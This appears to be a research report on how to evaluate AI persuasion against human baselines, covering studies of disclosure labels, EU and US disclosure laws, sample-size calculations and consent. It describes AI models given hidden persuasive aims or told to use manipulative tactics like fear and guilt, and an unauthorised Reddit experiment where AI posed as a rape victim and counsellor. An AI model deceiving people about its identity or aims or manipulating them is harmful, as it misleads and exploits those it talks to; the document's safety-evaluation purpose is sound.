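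Still, the two groups differed in what they believed about their partner. The share who thought their partner was an AI was 40 points higher with Claude. For this difference alone to produce Claude's 7.6-point lead, believing that the partner was an AI would have to make people 19 points more likely to go along with it, which is hard to believe. If the belief instead makes people less likely to go along, Claude's lead understates how much better it argued. The belief would also lower the human persuaders' success rate, because half the people talking to a human thought they were talking to an AI.

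People became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Their agreement with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the human persuaders' success hardly changed. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their overall agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference (60.0% against 59.1%). People may draw a stronger conclusion from one bad answer if they think it came from a machine, although the researchers didn't randomly assign that experience. A comparison based on one conversation with each partner can't detect such a change.

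In a second experiment, the AI model DeepSeek v3 did about as well as the human persuaders in the first. The second experiment didn't randomly assign people to DeepSeek or a human, so this comparison is weaker.

### Telling people that the partner is an AI

Researchers have often told people that they will talk to an AI. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) introduced their chatbot as "an advanced AI" before it discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with American voters. Researchers also told participants in two large studies of political persuasion, both published in December 2025, that their partner was an AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published one in *Science*, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later reused the instructions from that experiment. Lin and colleagues published the other in *Nature*, covering voters in the United States, Canada and Poland.

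Those two studies show that an AI can change the views of people who know it is an AI. But neither included human persuaders, so they can't show whether the AI would be more persuasive than a person known to be human. An evaluator could compare the AI results with human results from another study, but the topics, participants and persuaders would then differ along with the disclosure label.

A few researchers have compared a disclosed AI with people. Liu and colleagues cite a study in Hebrew by Havin and colleagues, in which an AI was as persuasive as human partners even when people knew it was an AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* compares videos of people with chatbots that claimed to be either human or AI. In its first experiment, Claude argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower university tuition that state residents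 pay. The human baseline was a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy. On a five-point scale, the video raised support by 0.349 points and the chatbot raised it by 0.363, averaged over its two stated identities. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Whether the chatbot claimed to be an AI or a human made no detectable difference, and the 95% interval rules out the AI identity reducing the chatbot's effect by more than about 18%. That interval applies to the claimed identity rather than to what people believed. If most people in both groups realised that they were chatting with an AI, the claim to be human had little chance to work. The video also differed from the chats in more than its author, since people couldn't argue with it and wouldn't have mistaken the teacher for a chatbot.

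### Developers' own evaluations

AI companies test their models for manipulation before release, but they don't always compare them with human persuaders. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the method behind the results Google DeepMind published for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers tested the model on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model tried to change their views on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. It always had a hidden goal, and in one version it was also told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt.

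Participants in the investment and supplement tests were told they were trying out a platform that used AI. They knew about the AI but not its goal, like the people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment who saw only the AI notice. In that experiment, revealing the aim and instructions cut persuasion by about half, so Gemini's results may not apply to users who know its goal.

The comparison group turned over cards that also favoured one side. The investment cards presented arguments attributed to financial analysts, and the supplement cards presented reviews from an invented focus group. The difference between Gemini and the cards therefore combines the effects of Gemini's arguments, the conversation and the different apparent source. It doesn't show whether Gemini manipulates people better than a human would.

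Gemini changed more minds than the cards on policies and investments, but on supplements, the version not told to manipulate strengthened fewer people's existing preferences than the cards did. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people distrust machines more on health, which would fit this result, but Akbulut and colleagues didn't vary what people knew about the source, so their experiment can't test that suggestion.

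According to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, OpenAI assessed its o1 model's persuasiveness mainly by having people rate how persuasive its messages seemed, while Anthropic's 2024 evaluation measured how much people's views changed after they read arguments by AI or humans. The evidence that AI labels lower ratings is clearer than the evidence that they reduce persuasion, so an evaluation based on ratings could understate how persuasive an AI is when its authorship is disclosed.

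Replacing the persuadee with a computer program avoids the problem of disclosure, because the program has no opinion of AI, but it can also change whether humans or AI persuade better. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, had humans and OpenAI's o3 try to persuade a program that responded only to relevant facts. When persuaders had to find out the program's information and preferences, o3 did no better than chance and the humans did moderately well. With human targets, o3 did better than the human persuaders, but its lead was significant only when persuaders could see what the target knew and valued.

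The table shows what participants knew in the main comparisons and, for context, in the studies without human persuaders. It includes the debates in which Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with other participants.

| Study | What participants were told | What they guessed | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Nothing about the partner's identity | Not asked | Online workers, tournament winners, debaters and canvassers |
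| Liu and colleagues | The partner could be a human or an AI | "AI": 91% with Claude, 51% with a human | Online workers competing for bonuses |
| Salvi and colleagues' debates | Their goal was not to work out who the opponent was | "AI": about 75% with GPT-4, 48% with a human | Other participants |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | The chatbot claimed to be a human or an AI | – | A video of a teacher |
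| *Science* and *Nature* studies, December 2025 | They would talk to an AI | – | None |
| Akbulut and colleagues | The platform used AI (investments and supplements) | – | None, only information cards |

### Would the AI still win if people knew?

Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether people will dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, but call the evidence for this weak. They cite Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants read short written messages. Those results may be a poor guide to a 14-minute conversation. We can get a rough idea of how much a label might matter by applying estimates from other experiments to Hackenburg and colleagues' result.

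In Ballot and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, the chatbot's effect was 13.76 points with a human label and 7.88 with an AI label, so it kept 57% of its effect when labeled as AI. In the first two of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points. If it also kept 57%, its effect would be 8.0 points, slightly below that of the elite debaters (8.3) and further below that of the coached ones (9.7), but still above that of the canvassers (6.9) and ordinary online workers (4.7). Subtracting the 5.88-point gap instead also gives 8.0 points, because the two AI effects happen to be almost equal.

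Gallegos and colleagues' estimates do not change the ranking. Their AI label reduced persuasion by about 10% compared with a human label but did not reduce it compared with no label. The next table uses the comparison with the human label because Ballot and colleagues made the same comparison. The ranges leave out uncertainty in the effect under the human label or, for the immigration chats, in the chatbot's average effect.

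| Estimate of the label effect | Share of the AI's effect lost (95% interval) | AI's effect with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues, written messages | 10% (27% loss to 7% gain) | 12.6 (10.2 to 14.9) |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, chats about immigration | 0% (18% loss to 18% gain) | 13.9 (11.4 to 16.4) |
| Ballot and colleagues, debates about COVID-19 | 43% (19% to 67% loss) | 8.0 (4.6 to 11.3) |

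A label would have to remove about 30% of the AI's effect to bring it level with the coached debaters, 40% for the uncoached debaters, and 66% for ordinary online workers. The first two intervals are entirely below 30%, but Ballot and colleagues' interval ranges from a loss that would leave the AI ahead of all three groups to one that would bring it level with ordinary workers.

None of these experiments closely matches Hackenburg and colleagues'. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and removing doubters may have inflated their result. The chats about immigration are closer in subject and form, but it's unclear how many people believed the chatbot's claim to be human.

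The calculation also assumes that every persuadee took the AI for a human until the label corrected them. If many had already guessed that it was an AI, the 13.9 points would already include much of the loss, and a label would take away little more. Some persuadees may likewise have taken the humans for AIs, which would make the human baseline too low. We can allow for both by assuming that the belief removes 43% of any persuader's effect:

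measured effect = effect if everyone believes the partner is human × (1 − 0.43 × share who believe it is an AI)

The last column estimates what would happen if everyone learned and believed the truth. The estimate assumes that persuadees guessed as Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did, so that 91% of those facing the AI and 51% of those facing a human thought they were talking to an AI.

| Persuader | Measured effect | True labels, if all had assumed a human | True labels, if they had guessed like the quiz takers |
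|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 13.9 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 9.7 | 12.4 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

With those guesses, the AI would stay ahead of everyone even under the largest of the three label effects, but it would lead the coached debaters by only 0.6 points. The humans would account for most of the reduction in its lead, because they would gain more from proof that they were human than the AI would lose from disclosing that it was an AI.

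Disclosure would have to reduce the AI's effect by more to erase its lead in raising donations. If the AI kept 57% of its effect, it would still raise 12.2 pence, nearly twice the canvassers' 6.6. But if disclosure removed 80%, as it did in Luo and colleagues' sales calls, the AI would raise only about 4.3 pence, less than the canvassers. A loss that large is less likely in a paid study, where people have agreed to talk.

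## What do the targets of real AI persuasion know about its source?

Outside of experiments, which assign labels at random, what people know about an AI persuader depends on how it reached them and whether anyone told them what it was.

Someone who opens ChatGPT knows that an AI will answer but may not know what instructions it has. The same was true of the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment who saw no warning about sponsored books.

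Companies and campaigns also use bots to contact people who didn't ask to talk to one. Luo and colleagues studied sales calls of this kind, and Xu and colleagues studied calls to truck drivers. Even without a disclosure, a customer who hears a sales offer knows roughly what the call is for.

Some AI text reaches people under a human name, for example when a customer service worker sends an AI's draft. The customer thinks a human wrote it and is partly right, because a human decided to send it and can answer for what it says.

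In an influence operation, accounts pose as ordinary citizens. Stanford HAI warns that such campaigns benefit because people struggle to tell AI text from human text. Readers can be wrong about who wrote a post, who sponsored it, and how many people hold the view, since one operator can run many accounts.

A scammer may instead use AI to imitate a particular person, so that the target is mistaken about exactly who is speaking. Known cases of covert accounts and impersonation are probably a skewed sample, because the most convincing ones are the least likely to be discovered.

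### The duty to tell people in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure in some of these situations. Its first paragraph concerns *providers*, the companies or other bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, a provider must design any system meant to interact directly with people so that they are clearly informed, no later than their first interaction with it, that they are dealing with an AI.

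The provider doesn't have to disclose the AI if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. In non-binding guidelines published two weeks before the article took effect, the European Commission (2026) interprets this exception as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. Knowing that chatbots exist is not enough. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers might attribute to a person does not. If a system is open to the public, the provider also has to consider children, older people and people who know little about AI.

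Nearly everyone recognised the chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* as an AI without a notice. EU law would probably still require a notice for a chatbot like this, to inform the few people who might not recognise it as an AI.

The notice only has to state that the other party is artificial. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or stating that a website's services use AI. Providers should add reminders where people are more likely to be misled or to become attached, as with financial advice, health advice and AI companions. The system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. Ballot and colleagues' chatbot, which was instructed to admit to being a chatbot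 if asked, would have met that requirement but not the main one, to notify people at the start.

Researchers can still run experiments like theirs. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. Rules on research ethics still apply. A separate exemption for testing a product before its release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company couldn't use it to test an undisclosed sales bot on its customers.

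None of this requires the provider to reveal what the AI is trying to achieve. The guidelines come closest on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as negotiating a contract or making a booking. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. That would tell people whose interests it serves, but not its instructions. A separate EU regulation requires advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* points out that it doesn't govern AI chatbots.

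### Marked content and published text

Article 50 also covers AI content that reaches people outside a conversation. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, so that software can detect where it came from. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only help with standard editing. Readers can't normally see the mark, so it doesn't by itself tell them that an AI wrote the text.

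*Deployers*, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, are mainly responsible for visible labels. They must label deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely seem authentic. They must also label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or public health.

But deployers don't have to label text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that reviewers must examine the substance, so a spelling check isn't enough. A campaign that checked its messages as carefully as Gallegos and colleagues checked theirs, and took responsibility for them, could probably publish them in the EU without a label.

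This labelling rule covers published text, so it doesn't apply to private messages. If an AI agent sends an email on its own, the recipient is interacting directly with an AI and must be told. If an employee properly reviews the AI's draft and sends it, the recipient is dealing with the employee, and no notice is necessary. The European Commission adds that a company can't escape the duty merely by giving staff the chance to step in. Two customers could therefore receive the same words from the same model, and only the one whose message was sent without proper review would have a right to know.

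The labelling duties also don't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even if they post a deepfake on social media. Someone who runs a few covert political accounts as a hobby might have no duty to label the posts, while a paid operation would. The guidelines treat any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, so on that reading a habitual scammer who clones voices must tell each victim that the voice is a deepfake.

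### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI began on schedule. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems. In Article 50 itself, which contains this duty, it changed only the paragraph on codes of practice.

The European Union delayed Article 50's rule on machine-readable marks until 2 December 2026 for providers of systems that were already on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had to comply from August. According to the European Commission, deployers don't have to label content generated before 2 August. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

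### Rules in the US states

In the United States, disclosure rules come mainly from the states. California's law on undisclosed bots has been in force since 1 July 2019, according to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, automated.

California made it illegal to use a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

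This prohibition applies only if the user hides that the author is a bot and also means to deceive people about the content. An undisclosed bot that made an accurate case for a candidate might therefore be legal. The wording also seems to exclude telephone calls, appeals for charity and requests to sign a petition.

A second California law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. It covers *companion chatbots*, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), operators must clearly tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. They must always tell users they know to be minors, and remind them at least every three hours. The law doesn't cover bots used only for customer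 service. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The EU requires a notice unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, while California's companion chatbot law requires one for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. If most adults would recognise a chatbot as an AI but a substantial minority would not, the provider would need a notice in the EU but might not in California.

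New York's law on AI companions, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users clearly and regularly that they are talking to an AI, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all users, not only minors, must get this reminder once every three hours.

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026, including California and New York. Oregon's and Washington's laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027. Maine, New Jersey and Utah have broader chatbot laws that aren't aimed at companions, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

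The companion laws do little about ordinary sales or campaign bots, because most of the laws exempt customer service and commerce tools. The three-hour reminders would also come too late for a typical persuasion attempt. The text chats in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with human persuaders lasted about 14 minutes, so only a notice at the start could have made a difference.

### Why a notice doesn't guarantee knowledge

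A company can obey a disclosure law while many of the people it contacts remain unaware of the AI, and people can recognise an AI that nobody disclosed. A simple formula combines the two:

share who believe the author is an AI = n × r + (1 − n × r) × g

Here *n* is the share of people the notice reaches, *r* is the share of those people who take it in, and *g* is the share of everyone else who think the author is an AI anyway.

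In König and colleagues' experiment, about 35% of people shown a small note under a nutrition text could later name the AI as the source (*r* ≈ 0.35). In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 31% of people who read unlabelled policy messages thought an AI wrote them (*g* = 0.31). With these values, a note shown to every reader would raise the share who thought an AI wrote the text from 31% to about 55%. If half of the readers received a copy without the note, the share would be only about 43%. This is a rough illustration, because the two experiments used different texts in different countries, and it assumes that people who miss a notice guess like people who never had one.

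In the British chatbot experiment, *g* was already close to 1, so a notice could add almost nothing. A notice adds the most when people would otherwise assume the author is human, but in those situations there is often no notice.

Notices may also become less effective as they become more common. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see everywhere, and advises providers to adapt notices to their setting. Banner blindness would lower *r* over time.

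König and colleagues found that few people mention the AI when they pass information on, so copying lowers *n*. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a message to a friend is using AI privately and has no duty to label it. Even if a machine-readable mark survives the copying, the friend won't see it. Platforms that only spread other people's content don't count as deployers either, so the guidelines encourage them to preserve labels but don't require it.

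For offenders, *n* is close to zero, even though the AI Act covers social media bots, open-source systems, and foreign deployers who direct AI content at people in the EU. A scammer already committing fraud has little reason to obey a labelling rule, and someone who runs their own copy of an open-source system can remove its notice.

### How often people suspect an AI without being told

When people see no disclosure, they can only guess whether an AI is involved. In the experiments described earlier, the share who suspected an AI without being told ranged from at most about 6% of readers in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* to nearly everyone who talked to the British campaign chatbot.

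These figures are only a rough guide to how people react to a stranger's message in daily life. Someone who gets a friendly text at home isn't expecting a researcher to trick them and may be less suspicious. But people who meet many bots on a platform may have learned to suspect everyone there, including real people.

The last two columns of the table are therefore judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

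| Situation | Stated source | Likely belief about the source | Is the aim known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot the person chose to open | An AI | An AI | Not if the operator has given it a hidden aim |
| A company or campaign bot that identifies itself | An AI, and for an agent also whom it acts for | An AI, if the person takes in the notice or recognises it anyway | Often in a sales call, but less often in a conversation about policy |
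| AI text sent under a human name | The human sender | The human sender, though some readers suspect an AI | Usually as well as if the sender had written it |
| A covert account in an influence operation | An ordinary member of the public | Usually a human, with more suspicion where people expect bots | No, and the sponsor is hidden too |
| A scam that imitates a particular person | That person | That person, unless the target becomes suspicious | No, because the request has a false purpose |

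## Which disclosure conditions should an evaluation with a human baseline use?

Participants in an evaluation should know as much about the author as a real target would. A scam victim sees no label, while someone in the EU who chats with a law-abiding campaign's bot sees an AI notice at the start. A company testing a general-purpose model has to consider both cases, so it needs more than one disclosure condition. Evaluators can choose the conditions and handle the results in five steps.

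1. Name a specific harm, who would suffer it, and what that person would know about the author, its aim and its sponsor. That knowledge defines the main condition. "Harmful persuasion" is too broad, because it covers both labelled chatbots and covert accounts.

2. Decide whether to measure skill or the effect of a deployment. To find out whether an AI argues better than people do, tell both groups the same thing about their partner. Liu and colleagues' statement that the partner could be "another human participant or an AI" is true for everyone. To find out what would happen if a campaign replaced its canvassers with a chatbot that identifies itself, tell each group the truth about its own partner. The result then combines the source effect and the label effect, but so would the campaign's decision.

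3. Add a second condition in which people know more, or less, than in the first. Many real targets fall somewhere between the two, for instance because they half-notice a label, and the two results give a range for them. The range is reliable only if the conditions really changed what people believed, and if knowing more consistently pushes persuasion in one direction.

4. Measure persuasion first, and then ask people what they noticed, who they thought the author was and what they thought it wanted. If people have several conversations, as in most of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, evaluators can ask about identity after the last one.

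5. Analyse everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including people who missed or disbelieved the label. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects people, makes this the main analysis and treats estimates for people who complied as a secondary check. Evaluators should screen out careless participants before assigning anyone. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr turned away 56 people for incoherent writing and 53 for failing both attention checks before assigning the rest to a notice, so these exclusions couldn't make the groups differ.

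### Arguments for hiding the AI and for disclosing it

The main argument for telling participants nothing about authorship is that a safety evaluation should test the worst case. If an AI that people take for a human persuades hardly anyone, a labelled AI is unlikely to do much better. A reassuring result would therefore cover both covert and labelled use, which it wouldn't if the test had used a label.

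But saying nothing doesn't produce the worst case if people recognise the AI anyway, as 91% of the quiz takers who talked to Claude did. Under the assumptions we used earlier for Hackenburg and colleagues' coached debaters, the AI's measured lead of about 4 points would grow to about 10 if everyone believed that every partner was human. That estimate uses the largest of the three label effects, and the lead would change much less with either of the others. Still, an evaluator who claims to have tested the worst case needs evidence that people took the AI for a person.

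The main argument for disclosure is that it is realistic. People who open a chatbot know it is an AI, and EU law requires a notice in most cases where that isn't obvious. This is a good argument for evaluations of lawful chatbots, but it doesn't apply to text that the law lets people publish unlabelled after a human has reviewed it. It also doesn't apply to scammers and covert accounts, which are much of the reason for testing persuasion.

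There is also an ethical argument for disclosure, which is that it doesn't mislead participants about who they are talking to. This is a good reason to avoid a false "human" label when a true statement would do, but a weak reason to prefer an AI notice to silence, because withholding a label is different from lying. Hackenburg and colleagues never told anyone that their partner was human. Everyone gave informed consent, and review bodies at the Oxford Internet Institute and the UK AI Security Institute approved the research. An AI notice can also leave another deception in place. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the chatbot hid its aim from them. The researchers obtained consent beforehand and told everyone at the end that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them.

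An evaluator who can run only one condition should consider which mistake would do more harm. If a company is deciding whether to release a model that criminals could misuse, underestimating how persuasive it is would be the worse mistake, so the test should leave out the label. If a regulator wants to know how much a labelled chatbot sways voters, the test should include the label.

### Three examples

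The table applies the first three steps to three possible harms.

| Case | Main condition | Second condition | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing test | No label, and the same false sender on AI and human emails | A warning beforehand that attackers use AI to write personal emails | Skilled writers with the same facts about each recipient |
| Disclosed campaign chatbot | The AI introduced as an AI and the canvassers as people | The same statement for both, that the partner could be a human or an AI | Canvassers with their usual scripts |
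| Covert social media account | AI and human comments under the same invented profiles | A notice that bots run some of the accounts | People paid to post as the same characters |

Criminals don't label their phishing emails "AI wrote this", so a warning from an employer is a more realistic condition for the phishing test. Evaluators should include genuine emails to see whether the warning improves participants' judgement or just makes them more suspicious of every email. They should also give the AI and the human writers the same information about recipients, which Heiding and colleagues didn't do, and record how long each email took to write. Participants can agree to receive emails without being told which ones are part of the test. Evaluators should count the clicks before asking participants who wrote the emails, because asking earlier would act as a warning.

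An evaluation of the campaign chatbot could take most of its design from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, but it would need to add human canvassers with equivalent instructions. If the AI is told to hide its aim, the canvassers should be told to hide theirs. If participants read the AI's instructions, they should also be able to read the canvassers' instructions.

The evaluator should also let people leave at any time and count everyone contacted. Of the 1,025 people who reached one of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure cards, only 5 quit while it was on screen, but this was a paid survey.

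For the covert account, people could agree to take part in a mock forum after being told that some details about its members may be invented. The AI and the human writers would use the same profiles, so that neither gains an advantage from a better life story. Evaluators should report persuasion per hour of human work as well as per comment, because one person can use AI to run many accounts, and comparing single comments doesn't capture that difference.

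### How many participants the evaluation needs

Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. A *d* of 0.15 corresponds to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's bound of 3.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs this many people in each of two groups:

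n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For d = 0.15, n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.0225, or about 700 people per group.

Testing for an interaction between source and label, meaning whether the label changes the AI's effect more than the human's, takes many more people. The test compares two differences, so it involves four averages instead of two, and each adds its own random error. Detecting an interaction of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 in all. That is four times the total for a single label contrast, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same ratio. Real interactions may well be smaller. If the label reduced the AI's effect by 0.15 standard deviations and the humans' effect by half that, the interaction would be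 0.075 and the evaluator would need about 22,000 people.

Many evaluators don't need to estimate the interaction between source and label. They can split an honestly labelled comparison into a label effect and a source effect with three groups (AI labelled as AI, AI labelled as human, and humans labelled as human). This takes about 2,100 people but requires a false label. An evaluator who doesn't want to lie can test each persuader both under its true label and under a statement that the partner could be an AI or a human. With about 2,800 people, this design can compare the AI with humans in both conditions, but it could easily miss a difference of 0.15 between the two comparisons.

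Measuring people's views beforehand and adjusting for them reduces all these sample sizes, because starting views explain much of the variation in final answers. If they explain a share R² of the variance, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − R². Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned for an R² of 45%, which multiplies the required sample by 0.55. This was realistic, since their published interval implies that starting views and topic together explained about 48%.

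The table gives the number of people per group, with the total in brackets, rounded to two significant figures.

| Goal, with 80% power | No baseline measurement | Baseline explains 45% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a label effect of 0.15 | 700 (1,400) | 380 (770) |
| Detect an interaction of 0.15 | 1,400 (5,600) | 770 (3,100) |
| Show that a label effect is smaller than 0.15, if it is really zero | 760 (1,500) | 420 (840) |
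| Detect a label effect of 0.15 at p < 0.005 | 1,200 (2,400) | 650 (1,300) |

The last row uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about what AI causes.

Evaluators should include the baseline answer in the statistical model instead of subtracting it from the final answer. An R² of 45% means the two answers have a correlation of 0.67. Subtracting would multiply the required sample by 2 × (1 − 0.67), or 0.66, while including the baseline in the model would multiply it by 0.55. If the correlation were below 0.5, subtracting would make the estimate less precise than ignoring the baseline.

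A phishing test has no comparable baseline, because people can't click on an email before they receive it. A *d* of 0.15 is a gap in click rates of 7.5 percentage points when about half of recipients click, and 4.5 points when about a tenth do.

These calculations describe a label's average effect, including on people whose beliefs about authorship it didn't change. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the AI label changed that belief for about 64% of readers, compared with no label. An effect of 0.15 on those readers would average 0.096 across all readers, and detecting it without a baseline would take about 1,700 people per group. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the notice raised the share who believed they were talking to an AI by only one percentage point, so the same calculation gives about 7 million people per group. A small pilot that asks participants who see no label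 who they think the author is can show whether a label comparison is worth running.

The human persuaders may cost more than the participants. In the four-group test of an interaction, two groups talk to humans, for a total of about 2,800 conversations. At 14 minutes each and the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers, these would cost about £91,000, or £50,000 with a baseline measurement, plus waiting time and bonuses.

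*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers and concluded that uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves what people can do, should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. Description is useful in persuasion research too, because transcripts can show whether a notice makes people argue back. But the claim that an AI out-persuades humans is about averages, and detailed descriptions of a few conversations can't establish it. Evaluators who can run only a few conversations can still describe them well, as long as they report wide intervals and don't present a non-significant result as proof that there is no difference.

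### Should the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person?

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to human response speed and length, it seemed more human but lost its lead over the coached debaters. These limits therefore change both what people suspect and what the AI can do, and whether to use them depends on the harm being tested. A scammer who uses AI to pose as a new friend has to make it look like a person is typing, so a test of that harm should include the limits. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI doesn't need them, and a test that imposed them would understate its effect.

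Someone who wants to hide an AI loses little by delaying its replies, because the software can hold thousands of other conversations while it waits, but a length limit reduces the information that the AI can supply. Evaluators could test one version of the AI with only delays, one with only short messages and one with both. If the delayed version persuaded more people than the unrestricted one, a likely explanation would be that the delay hid the AI, though people may also read more carefully when messages arrive slowly. Long messages and long gaps are normal on forums and in email, so the AI may need no limits there.

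Evaluators can also reduce the gap by removing limits on the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and their persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. They acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed the humans compared with settings where people can paste prepared answers. Professional campaign staff would have prepared answers, so an evaluator asking whether AI could replace them should let the human persuaders use such answers, perhaps by preloading approved text into the platform. This also fits the guideline in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that a comparison shouldn't give the AI a better interface as well.

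### Reporting the human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and justify whatever they compare the AI with instead. The standard covers chemical and biological evaluations, but these requirements suit persuasion evaluations equally well.

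A persuasion test also needs a record of what each person involved knew. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting separately whether participants, administrators, outcome scorers and analysts knew who was in which group. A test with a human baseline needs to report what the human persuaders knew too, because rivalry and money can change how hard people try. In Hackenburg and colleagues' single-blind experiments, the debaters knew they were competing with an AI and earned more the closer they came to its results. An evaluation can tell persuaders about the competition and still hide the AI from persuadees, but it needs to report what each group was told.

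The guidelines include a template for stating a result, with the population, the comparison, the effect and its limits. For persuasion, the statement should also include what participants were told about their partner and what they believed. Liu and colleagues' main result might then read: "Among about 700 American quiz takers who were told that their partner could be a human or an AI, those who talked to Claude chose the answer their partner favored 7.6 percentage points more often than those who talked to online workers competing for bonuses. About 91% of those who talked to Claude and 51% of those who talked to a person thought their partner was an AI." The second sentence makes clear that the result doesn't describe an AI passing as human. The guidelines still need testing, since nobody has shown that following them improves research.

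### Consent, deception and debriefing

Evaluators who withhold or misstate the author's identity need participants' consent. Researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment without consent on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025.

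The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, reported in *META* (2025) that the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used another AI model to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, in order to tailor comments to them. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators say they would have refused permission.

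The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They had a point about labels, because an evaluator can't use labelled comments to measure how well a covert account persuades. But people can consent without knowing which comments an AI wrote. They can join a mock forum after being told that some accounts may be artificial. Evaluators can also recruit from a pool of people who have agreed in advance to studies involving deception, as Ballot and colleagues did. Either approach may attract unusually trusting people or make participants more suspicious, but an evaluator can measure and report suspicion.

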